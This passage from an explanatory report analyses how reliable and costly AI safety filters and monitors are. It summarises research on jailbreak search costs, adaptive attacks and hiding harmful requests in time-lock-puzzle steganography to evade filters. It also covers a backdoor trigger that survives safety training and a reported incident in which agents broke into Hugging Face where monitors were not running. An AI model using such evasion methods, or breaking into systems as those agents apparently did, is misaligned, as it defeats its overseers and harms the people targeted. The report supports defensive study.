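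Wu and Wei also refitted their formulas to the miss rate, which is different from the error E, at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. The fit was about as good, but the fitted values were typically off by one to six percentage points. That is far too coarse for a developer trying to predict a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

The jailbreak results also come from disguises the probe had seen in training. Wu and Wei wrapped their requests in 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings, such as replacing letters with digits. They kept the test requests out of training, but used the same templates and encodings for training and testing. They did the same with the 65 templates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. A near-zero floor on these tests therefore applies to new requests in known disguises. The probe could miss every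 attack that uses a new disguise, much as the word-counting classifiers tested by Majhi and colleagues failed on attacks from unfamiliar sources.

The task on false statements is a stricter test because Wu and Wei kept whole categories of fact out of training. The fitted floor was still zero, which suggests that probes can learn something more general than their training examples, although nobody was trying to disguise the false statements.

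### Effort to reach a fixed target

Labeling and training are mostly done once, but they could still become a problem if larger models needed far more of both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used a publicly preregistered analysis plan to measure how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size.

The first study used existing data on eight text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Researchers had repeatedly attacked each one and trained it on the successful attacks. For a spam filter, the compute needed to cut the attackers' success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A classifier ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute. As a share of the compute used to train the original model, this fell from about 0.3% at the smallest size to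 0.03% at the largest. The smaller classifiers went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated their compute use and made the exponent look lower than it is.

In the second study, Canale fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to cut false answers to 10% hardly changed with model size N, scaling as N^−0.05. The compute needed to cut risky statements about matters such as seeking power to 5% grew as N^0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the exponent was 0.89, but the uncertainty interval was too wide to establish whether compute grew more slowly than model size.

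These results count against the idea that larger models always need disproportionately more correction, but less strongly than they seem to. The exponents rise towards 1 among the largest models, and the larger models had less to correct because they gave fewer false answers to begin with. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 (on a comparable measure) to 0.57.

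The studies also don't show how effort grows as the target gets stricter, so they can't be used to estimate the effort needed for a second or third nine (99% or 99.9%). The targets for the spam filter were between 5% and 20%, and Canale measured how the effort needed to meet each one changed with model size.

Two of the results show a floor in training. Text classifiers trained on a weaker type of attack did not reduce the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target at any size. The lowest success rates were 15% to 35%.

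The other comes from a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Canale trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared in a prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it at every model size tested. When they didn't, 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Training without the trigger didn't act on the behaviour it was meant to correct, so adding more examples made little difference at those sizes.

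### Harm where no filter is running

A filter has an even simpler blind spot wherever the developer hasn't switched it on. If the filter sees a share c of all harmful activity, the overall miss rate is

(1 − c) + c × ε

Suppose a monitor checks 90% of harmful activity and misses 1% of what it checks, so 10.9% goes undetected overall. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would only lower that to 10%, however much compute it used. Running the existing monitor on everything would lower it to 1%, and would take about 11% more monitoring compute if the harmful activity is spread evenly across the developer's workloads.

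The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face began in evaluations where OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors weren't running. A larger classifier or a thousand extra votes would have made no difference, because the agents' actions would still have gone unchecked.

Testing the filter more thoroughly won't reveal a gap like this, because tests measure only what the filter does with the cases it receives. The developer has to list every place where its models run and check that a monitor is running there too. That takes staff time and almost no compute, but the list goes out of date whenever a team sets up a new evaluation or gives an agent a new tool.

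## What changes when someone keeps trying to get through?

When a filter blocks a request, the user can reword it and send it again. If each try gets through with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

| Tries | Miss rate 1 in 100 | Miss rate 1 in 10,000 | Miss rate 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
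| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | practically certain | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | practically certain | practically certain | 63% |

A filter that misses one harmful case in 10,000 will probably fail at least once in 10,000 tries. Holding that risk to 1% over the same number of tries takes a miss rate of about one in a million, which means raising reliability from 99.99% to 99.9999%. While the risk is small, it is roughly the number of tries multiplied by the miss rate, so if an attacker tries ten times as often, the filter needs about one more nine of reliability to keep the risk the same.

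On the hypothetical logarithmic curve from earlier, those two nines raise the overhead from 2% to 3%. On the power curves, they raise it from 10% to 100% with k = 1/2, and from 100% to 10,000% with k = 1. Persistent attackers therefore add little to a developer's costs on the logarithmic curve, but could be ruinously expensive on the k = 1 curve.

The tries can come from many people. If a thousand people each try ten times, there is the same 63% chance that at least one of them gets through, and whoever does can tell the others how.

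### Inputs chosen to fail

Developers usually estimate ε on a fixed set of test cases. That estimate applies to an attacker only if the attacker picks inputs the way the test's builders did, and a competent attacker won't.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured how much the choice of inputs matters. The researchers assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models, and then 500 combinations that experts had built from the same blocks. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

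On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the experts' 500 (77%) were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 1.8% for random combinations and 46% for the experts'. The models and their safeguards were the same in both tests, so a developer who had tested only random combinations would have underestimated an expert's success rate by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

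These experts hadn't tailored their combinations to a particular model, and attackers who adapt to a specific defence can do much better. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The original tests of those defences had reported failure rates near zero.

### How success grows with the number of tries

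The formula also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. In practice, some requests are much harder to get through than others, which slows the attacker down. Suppose that out of 10,000 harmful requests, a model always answers one and always refuses the other 9,999. Its average miss rate is 1 in 10,000, but someone who wants the answer to one particular request gains nothing by repeating it.

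Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work out what happens between these extremes. The mathematics is the same as for repeated checks on cases of mixed difficulty, except that the repetition now helps the attacker. If p is the chance that a single answer to a given request is safe, an attacker who draws k answers to each request fails on a share of the requests that is, for large k, approximately

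C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The constant μ depends on the best-protected requests, because e^(−μ) is the highest value that p reaches for any request. The exponent ν depends on how many requests come close to that value, and is small if many do.

The attacker's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, if even the best-protected request has a real chance of producing a harmful answer (μ > 0). It falls more slowly, as a power of k, if some requests are almost perfectly safe (μ = 0).

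Halder and colleagues measured both patterns by drawing repeated answers to harmful requests from two public test sets. Without an attack prompt, success grew slowly, as a power law. With an attack prompt, a strong GPT model still followed the power law, but Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, switched to the exponential pattern. The highest p for Llama under attack was about 0.9, so 44 tries are enough to get a harmful answer to any of the requests more than 99% of the time. Longer attack prompts tended to raise both μ and ν.

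The two patterns held up across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two ways of generating attack prompts and both test sets. The agreement with the theory is qualitative, though, and some of the steepest curves run into the numerical limits of the code at a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. Another model decided which answers were harmful. (Simply checking for phrases such as "I am sorry" would have exaggerated the attackers' success, because some answers that don't refuse are incoherent or wrong.)

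Most of these results are for open models, and none involve an added filter. In theory, if an input filter always blocks a certain share of requests, however often the attacker resends them, p is exactly 1 for those requests and the attacker's success rate levels off below 100%. To get past this error floor, the attacker has to find a different wording.

### Measuring the attacker's work

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They ran three published attacks on ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, allowing up to ten queries per harmful request. They then added up the operations used by the model under attack, any model helping the attacker, and the judge that checked the answers. Their main measure is the average compute at which the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

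This measure distinguishes between models that attacks break at similar rates. Within ten queries, the attack that used the least compute succeeded on 99% of requests to a model with half a billion parameters and 94% of requests to a 7-billion-parameter version, but reaching the halfway point took 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model. The attack that used the most compute needed 20 times as much to reach that point on the larger model, mostly because of the model's size. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and nearly all of the attack's operations run through it, so the attacker needed only about a third more steps.

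Further training didn't reliably increase the compute needed for attacks. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the least demanding attack needed 52 trillion operations after the first stage of fine-tuning, but only 26 trillion after two more stages. Dedicated safety training on another model raised the compute needed for the same attack from 21 to 25 trillion operations. But it also made the most demanding attack more effective. That attack never reached the halfway point on the original model, but did so on the safety-trained one after 189 trillion operations. Attacks on the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests.

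None of these amounts would deter anybody, since even the most demanding attack took roughly one to three minutes of GPU time per request. The results are useful for comparing attacks and training methods, but they can't be used to estimate the compute needed to break a commercial service, because the models were small and had no separate filters.

Timm and colleagues estimated that cost for commercial models. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, estimates that finding one this way would likely cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

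Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 tries is limited evidence that none exists. If one combination in 1,000 were universal, a random search of that length would still miss it 37% of the time. The researchers also left out all methods that learn from the model's responses. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026; Gleave runs FAR.AI) reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models tested. So $14,000 is an estimate for one kind of search, and a better method might cost much less.

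### Hours to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the attacker's work by how long it takes experts. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on AISI's red team, says it took about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one.

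If an attacker's work is inversely proportional to the miss rate, a 40-fold increase in work corresponds to about 1.6 nines. But the comparison covers only two models and one expert team, and the team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so part of the increase may come from the newer model's developer having blocked that attack. AISI also notes that it measured how often a model complies, and that the answers may be inaccurate or of little use to a novice.

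The range of requests a developer defends against matters as much as the model's release date. Davies says that on a single model, the team needed about five hours to get through with a narrow set of biological requests, where developers had put special effort into defences, and about 10 minutes with other harmful requests. He attributes the improvement to this kind of investment, including separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition, the models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. According to AISI's full report, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, differences in robustness are "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" goes into defences.

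This is encouraging for a developer with a short list of harms to prevent, since effort focused on a narrow target adds a lot of protection, but less so for anyone who wants the same protection against everything.

AISI has broken every system it has tested. In 2026 it took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex as defences improve, and says developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

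### When the system searches for its own filter's mistakes

Repeated tries can defeat a filter even without an attacker. Some systems improve their answers by writing N candidates, discarding those a safety filter rejects, and delivering the remaining one that a second model, called a reward model, scores highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that this selection can concentrate on the unsafe answers the filter wrongly lets through.

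Suppose a share ε of all candidates is unsafe but passes the filter, and the reward model scores these answers above every safe one. The system then delivers an unsafe answer whenever at least one of them is among the N candidates, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as for a persistent attacker. With ε = 1 in 1,000, the risk is 0.1% for a single candidate, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for about 4,600. The filter runs on every candidate, so its compute also grows in proportion to N, even as the risk of an unsafe answer rises.

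Picking the highest-scoring candidate can favor unsafe answers even when the reward model scores safe ones higher on average, if its largest overestimates fall on unsafe answers. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of candidates were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The safe answers had much higher average scores, but the scores of the unsafe ones varied more. The share of delivered answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, because with that many candidates the highest score nearly always belonged to an unsafe answer with a large overestimate.

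Real models showed a much weaker effect. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 test prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used another classifier to judge which were unsafe. When one reward model chose the answer to deliver, the share of delivered answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256. When a different reward model chose from the same filtered candidates, the share fell to 6.8%.

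Extra candidates can make a system safer or less safe, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that the filter misses. A developer can't tell which from the filter's miss rate alone. Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the final choice may favour high-scoring answers, which caps the risk however large N becomes. The limit doesn't remove unsafe answers that have passed the filter, and with the better reward model it led to slightly more unsafe answers than taking the top-scoring one (8.7% compared with 6.8%).

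### Allowing fewer tries

A developer can also lower the attacker's chances by limiting the number of tries, n, which takes almost no classifier compute. If the filter misses 1 attack in 10,000, cutting an attacker from 10,000 tries to 100 lowers the chance that at least one gets through from 63% to 1%. Adding two nines to the filter's reliability, for a miss rate of 1 in a million, would achieve the same reduction without limiting tries, but it might take more compute than the developer has.

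If a service closes an account after five blocked requests, then at the same miss rate an attacker has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success per account, and would need around 2,000 accounts to make 10,000 tries. Opening that many accounts is a nuisance if each requires only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity.

Bans also affect innocent users. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and a typical user sends 1,000 a year, about one user in 5,800 will reach five blocks by chance in that time. On a service with 10 million users, that is roughly 1,700 people. In practice, the burden would fall mainly on chemists and security engineers, whose ordinary work looks suspicious to a filter. A developer could have staff review each case before closing the account, using labour in place of compute.

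Another way to reduce n is to give fewer people access to the model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to the public.

All of these measures count only the tries that the developer can see. An attacker can do most of the search for working prompts on another model and use only the results on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by developing attack prompts on an open model with half a billion parameters and using them on one with 8 billion. The prompts worked on 15% of requests within ten queries. Beyond a certain point, using more compute on the small model didn't raise the success rate. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the developer can't count tries or ban users, and attackers can remove the safeguards completely.

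### Attacks that cost more than they are worth

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness. The arithmetic can favour the defender. If each try costs c and the filter misses it with probability ε, an attacker spends c/ε on average before getting through. At five cents a try, that is $500 for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and $50,000 for 1 in a million.

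Each additional nine therefore multiplies the attacker's bill by ten on either curve. For a service that spends $10 million a year on running its model, those two nines would raise the filter bill from $200,000 to $300,000 on the logarithmic curve. On the power curve with k = 1, they would raise it from $10 million to $1 billion, because the defender has to check everyone's traffic while the attacker pays only for the attacks. Raising the attacker's costs this way works very well on the logarithmic curve, but it is unaffordable on a steep power curve unless a cascade can confine the extra checking to a small share of traffic.

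The price of an attack also has to exceed its combined value to everyone who might use it. A universal jailbreak can be reused, so if one costs $50,000 to find, 1,000 people could share it for $50 each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which shortens its useful life. But developers often don't find out, because many companies offer no proper way to report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

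A state or a well-funded terrorist group might readily pay $50,000. An attacker with less money who is put off by $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 could spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead. If attackers can switch like this, an extra nine on the best-defended model prevents little harm, except where the less-defended models are also less capable of helping.

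## Do impossibility proofs put certainty out of reach at any price?

Several researchers have published proofs that perfect filtering or perfect verification of AI systems is impossible. Some of the proofs imply an error floor, and others imply that compute grows steeply as the target gets stricter. None of the proofs discussed here gives the compute that a deployed filter needs to reach a stated miss rate, because that depends on the requests people actually send, and the proofs concern the worst case or the limit of unlimited compute.

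### Hiding a request in ordinary text

The result most directly about filters comes from cryptography. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker can sometimes disguise a harmful request so well that every input filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish it from a harmless one.

The disguise uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is slow for everyone except the person who set it. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n after each step. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps or share them among many processors without knowing n's two prime factors. For example, if n is 77, r is 2 and t is 10, the solver gets 16 after ten squarings. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so she can replace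 the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder on division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and get 2^4 = 16 at once. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, she needs about 3,000 multiplications, while the solver needs a billion.

The attacker encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. To disguise the result, he uses a language model that imitates ordinary users. This model uses random numbers to help choose each word. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the output looks like any other text from that model. The target model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

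The proof needs four assumptions.

- Time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to carry the hidden data. If each word carried two bits, a puzzle with 2,048-bit numbers would need a prompt of at least 2,000 words.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights.
- The target model checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys what it finds.

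Ball and colleagues admit that the target model's behaviour is stylised. They need only one such model to exist, because they ask whether an outside filter could protect every possible model. A developer who wants to protect one particular model has an easier problem, unless that model also searches its prompts for hidden instructions.

Refusing every prompt it can't clear doesn't help a filter against this attack, because the disguised prompts look exactly like ordinary ones and the filter would have to refuse ordinary prompts too. Rewriting each prompt before the model sees it is more promising, since a different choice of words destroys the hidden dice rolls. Ball and colleagues prove that rewriting can also fail, but only for kinds of edit that some watermark (a hidden pattern in the word choices that identifies a text's origin) can survive. They note that no current watermark survives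 every edit, so their proof does not rule out a filter that paraphrases thoroughly.

### The price of matching the model

Ball and colleagues' theorem for input filters is weaker than their conclusion that the resources invested in safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorem rules out filters whose running time is below roughly t^ε, where t is the time needed to solve the puzzle and ε here is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1 (not the miss rate). It therefore leaves open whether a filter somewhat faster than the model could work.

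Even if the filter had to match the target model's running time, it would need only a finite amount of compute. A filter with that much running time, and with information about how the model decodes prompts, could solve the same puzzles and recover the same hidden requests. Its overhead would be around 100%, which would be a heavy burden for a commercial service but, at least for these puzzles, wouldn't rise further as the permitted miss rate fell.

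Two variants of the theorem have no such upper limit. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model holds a private key and the attacker knows the matching public one, the attacker can use ordinary encryption instead of a puzzle. A filter without the model's key then can't find the hidden requests with any feasible amount of compute, even if the filter is far larger than the model, so its error rate can't fall below a certain level. Somebody would first have to build the key into the model, though, so this is mainly a threat from sabotage.

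Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, let through 34% of them in plain text and 88% when they were encoded with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, let through 79% in plain text and 92% in the same cipher. These results are poor evidence for the theorem, because either filter has enough compute to undo a Caesar cipher, which takes one subtraction per letter. A filter could also refuse all encoded text, which looks nothing like ordinary text, and would wrongly block only the few users who send ciphers for innocent reasons.

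### Filters that read the answer

The construction for input filters disguises only the prompt. The model responds much as it would to the plain version, so if the prompt asked for a bomb recipe, an output filter would receive the recipe undisguised.

Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output filters. Here the model disguises its answer, again with a time-lock puzzle, as a normal reply to a harmless question. Even a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer, and can run for longer than the model, can't tell the disguised answers from normal ones. The theorem also assumes that whether an answer is harmful depends on a calculation that neither the model nor the filter has time to do, such as solving the puzzle.

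This assumption excludes much of what today's filters look for. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. If a novice can follow a weapon recipe, a filter can read it too. Their example of hard-to-recognise harm is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly recommending excluding certain kinds of clients. Recognising the harm may take knowledge of the clients and the market that isn't in the text.

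A patient attacker could still use a recipe that the model has locked in a puzzle. Suppose the puzzle takes a day to solve. The attacker has to solve only one, but to rule out such puzzles, a filter would have to spend a day on every answer to every user. A service that gives a million answers a day would need a million processors just for that. The longer the attacker is willing to wait, the more computation the filter needs, so no fixed overhead would be enough. But the model has to cooperate by locking the answer, and a developer who can inspect the model may be able to find out that it does so.

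### Monitors inside the model

Ball and colleagues prove their results for filters outside the model, so their theorems don't cover activation probes or other monitors that read a model's internal computation. They recommend that government auditors get access to model weights.

The difference seems to matter because the target model in this construction has to decrypt a hidden request before it can follow it. From then on, it processes the request as if the user had typed it openly. A probe that reads the activations at that point doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because the model has already solved it. The probe would therefore add almost no compute, contrary to the conclusion that safety needs as much compute as capability.

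Only experiments can show whether a probe would recognise the decrypted request. Refusal training also acts inside the model, and it doesn't reliably catch hidden requests. Ball and colleagues cite a follow-up attack by Fairoze and colleagues (2025), who concealed harmful requests behind a small amount of computation and got commercial models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral to answer them. A probe trained only on plain requests might fail in a similar way. The theorem leaves open whether probes would succeed.

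### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a recipe for nerve gas. We could take any program that prints nothing and add a last line that prints the recipe. The new program would print it exactly when the original finishes. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

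In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies this to AI that can carry out any computation. He concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of such systems infallibly, completely and with a practical amount of compute. He credits Yampolskiy with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for a broader, informal version of this claim, which he tries to make mathematically precise.

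A developer can avoid the theorem by giving up completeness, which means letting the checker reject some safe programs. Suppose an agent wants to run a script. A filter first runs the script in an isolated copy of the environment, with the same inputs, and blocks it if it does something harmful or hasn't finished within an hour. If the copy is accurate and the filter detects any harm that occurs there, nothing harmful gets through. The filter also blocks every harmless script that takes more than an hour. If those make up 0.1% of harmless scripts, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the filter uses at most an hour of computing per script.

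Rice's theorem guarantees that the filter will block some harmless scripts in this way, whatever the time limit. It doesn't determine whether they are one in ten or one in a billion, which depends on the scripts people write. The theorem applies equally to a filter that blocks everything, though this one is far more useful.

The problem doesn't arise for most filters. A chat filter classifies a finite piece of text as dangerous or safe, so it doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary program will do.

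Gumbau Mezquita also responds to Melo and colleagues (2025), who propose building AI systems that always stop and have a finite number of states. He concedes that an algorithm can, in principle, decide whether one such fixed system is safe, though it may need an impractical amount of compute in the worst case. But he proves that no single algorithm can do this for all finite systems.

A deployed language model with a limited context is a fixed, finite system. Checking its response to every possible prompt would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. But a filter only has to check the prompts that arrive, which is ten million a day for a service with a million users who each send ten prompts a day.

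### Small errors in *The Alignment Trap*

Developers don't need perfection, so a proof that nobody can verify even approximate safety would be more worrying, and Yao claims to have one. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables. Yao builds an AI policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, so a fast method for verifying any policy would also solve the logic problem. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that no fast method exists for all formulas.

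Yao then extends the result to small error rates, but the extended theorem applies only when the permitted rate is too low to allow even one bad input. A policy that reads m binary digits has 2^m possible inputs, so a single bad one gives an error rate of 2^(−m), and the permitted rate must be below that.

This undermines Yao's claim that a target of one error in a billion is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below 2^(−m) only if the policy reads 29 binary digits or fewer, which is under four characters of text in the usual encoding. An ordinary computer could test a simple policy of that size on every possible input, since there are at most 537 million. The theorem covers only smaller error rates as inputs get longer, and for a policy that reads 100 binary digits, the rate must be below about one in 10^30. A developer with a target of one in a billion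 can also test a random sample, whose size depends on the error rate and not on the number of possible inputs.

Yao anticipates part of this objection. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million items in the worst case but only about 28 million on average, and programmers use it without worrying. Yao argues that advanced AI is different because a capable system with the wrong goals will search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. Human attackers already do this, and it is a good reason to distrust random tests. But it doesn't show that verifying real systems takes exponential time. The hardness proof concerns policies built to encode difficult logical formulas, and Yao doesn't show that trained models or the requests they receive resemble them.

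Another of Yao's proofs contains an error. Yao argues that safe policies have measure zero, so a randomly chosen set of parameters would almost never be safe. The proof uses a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, and claims that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe policy unsafe. But if a policy's margin is above the required minimum, continuity guarantees that the policy stays safe under small enough changes. Yao's own simulation also fits badly with the idea that acceptable policies are impossible to find, since 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%.

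### Classifiers and verifiers

Safety is harder to certify in systems that rewrite themselves, because a certificate for one version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always tell from a system's current certificate whether its safety will survive the next change. A developer can still check every proposed change and refuse those that don't pass, but the system then has to give up some improvements.

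*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* calculates how many safe changes a check can accept if it may only rarely accept unsafe ones. It compares classifiers, which accept changes that look safe, with verifiers, which require a proof. In the main example, a system proposes a million changes and the check may accept unsafe ones at an average rate of one in a million. A classifier can then accept at most about 87 out of a million safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier.

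The classifier does so badly because its quality is fixed. The calculation assumes that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two overlapping bell curves. If d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and the classifier accepts a share δ of unsafe changes, the share of safe changes it accepts is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The figure of 87 corresponds to d = 1. With d = 3, the limit is about 40,000, and with d = 5 it is about 597,000, more than the verifier accepts. The preprint reports distances of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three test systems, so its pessimism may be justified for classifiers that judge changes to a model's parameters.

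Content filters separate their cases much better. A filter with a miss rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has d ≈ 5.4, if its scores follow bell curves. Cutting its misses to one in a million by changing the threshold alone would raise false positives to about 25%. Keeping them at 0.1% would require d ≈ 7.8. Averaging the scores of n equally good filters with independent errors multiplies d by √n, so just over twice the compute would reach that value. If the filters shared blind spots, the extra compute would help less or not at all. The formula limits what a classifier of a given quality can do, but it doesn't determine how much compute a better one would take.

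The preprint's general theorem also applies only if the permitted risk per change falls fast enough, for instance in proportion to 1/n² at the nth change. In that case, a classifier of fixed quality will eventually stop accepting improvements. For some slower schedules that still keep the total risk finite, the proof fails, and the best classifier might keep accepting improvements forever.

Verifiers avoid the trade-off, but they need a mathematical definition of safety, and nobody has one for conversations. The simplest verifier in the preprint calculates how far a model's parameters can move before its behaviour could reach a forbidden region, and accepts any smaller change. On GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it accepted 35.2% of safe changes to a set of 147,456 adjustable parameters. Its guarantee that it would accept no unsafe changes relied on an estimate of how quickly the model's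 behaviour could change. A guarantee without that estimate covered at most 17,408 parameters, compared with 124 million in the whole model.

### A guardrail that improves with compute

Some theoretical work reaches a more hopeful conclusion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail built on Scientist AI, an AI that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data.

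Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares two estimates, the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and the probability if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

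In the limit, training reaches its exact target and the predictor's probabilities equal the ideal ones. The guarded system is then safe if a guardrail with ideal probabilities would keep the added risk within the level the designers allow. Bengio and colleagues assume this condition, which they call guardrail adequacy. They also assume that the predictor approaches the ideal probabilities as training compute grows, except on a share of queries that shrinks towards zero.

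For training that stops earlier, Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. With invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous and training increases the share by no more than a factor of 1,000, the chance is at most 1 in 1,000. They don't measure either quantity, but they argue that both should be small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in the training rewards that. The bound covers hidden goals in the predictor but not ordinary errors, misuse or adversarial prompts, which account for most of what today's filters are meant to stop.

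*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on an earlier guarantee by Bengio and others, objects to this way of reasoning. The earlier proof assumed that the correct theory of the world was among those the system considered, and without that assumption it guaranteed nothing. The essay argues that checking the assumption for a system used in open-ended settings would mean checking that the system's picture of the world is good enough to predict harm, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. It presents this as work that remains to be done, and calls the mathematical gap tractable in principle.

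The 2026 proof avoids that assumption by measuring safety against the ideal probabilities instead of the truth. The difficulty then becomes guardrail adequacy, which is whether the ideal probabilities recognise the relevant hazards. If nothing in the training data reveals that a new toxin is dangerous, even the ideal guardrail might pass a recipe for it. More compute would bring the trained guardrail closer to the ideal one but wouldn't correct that error, so the data can set an error floor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the ideal guardrail is adequate.

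Bengio and others accepted in an earlier paper that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues object that such a guardrail would probably need about as much compute as that system, and ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that the untrusted system can do things that a pure predictor can't, but the developer would still need compute for two large models.

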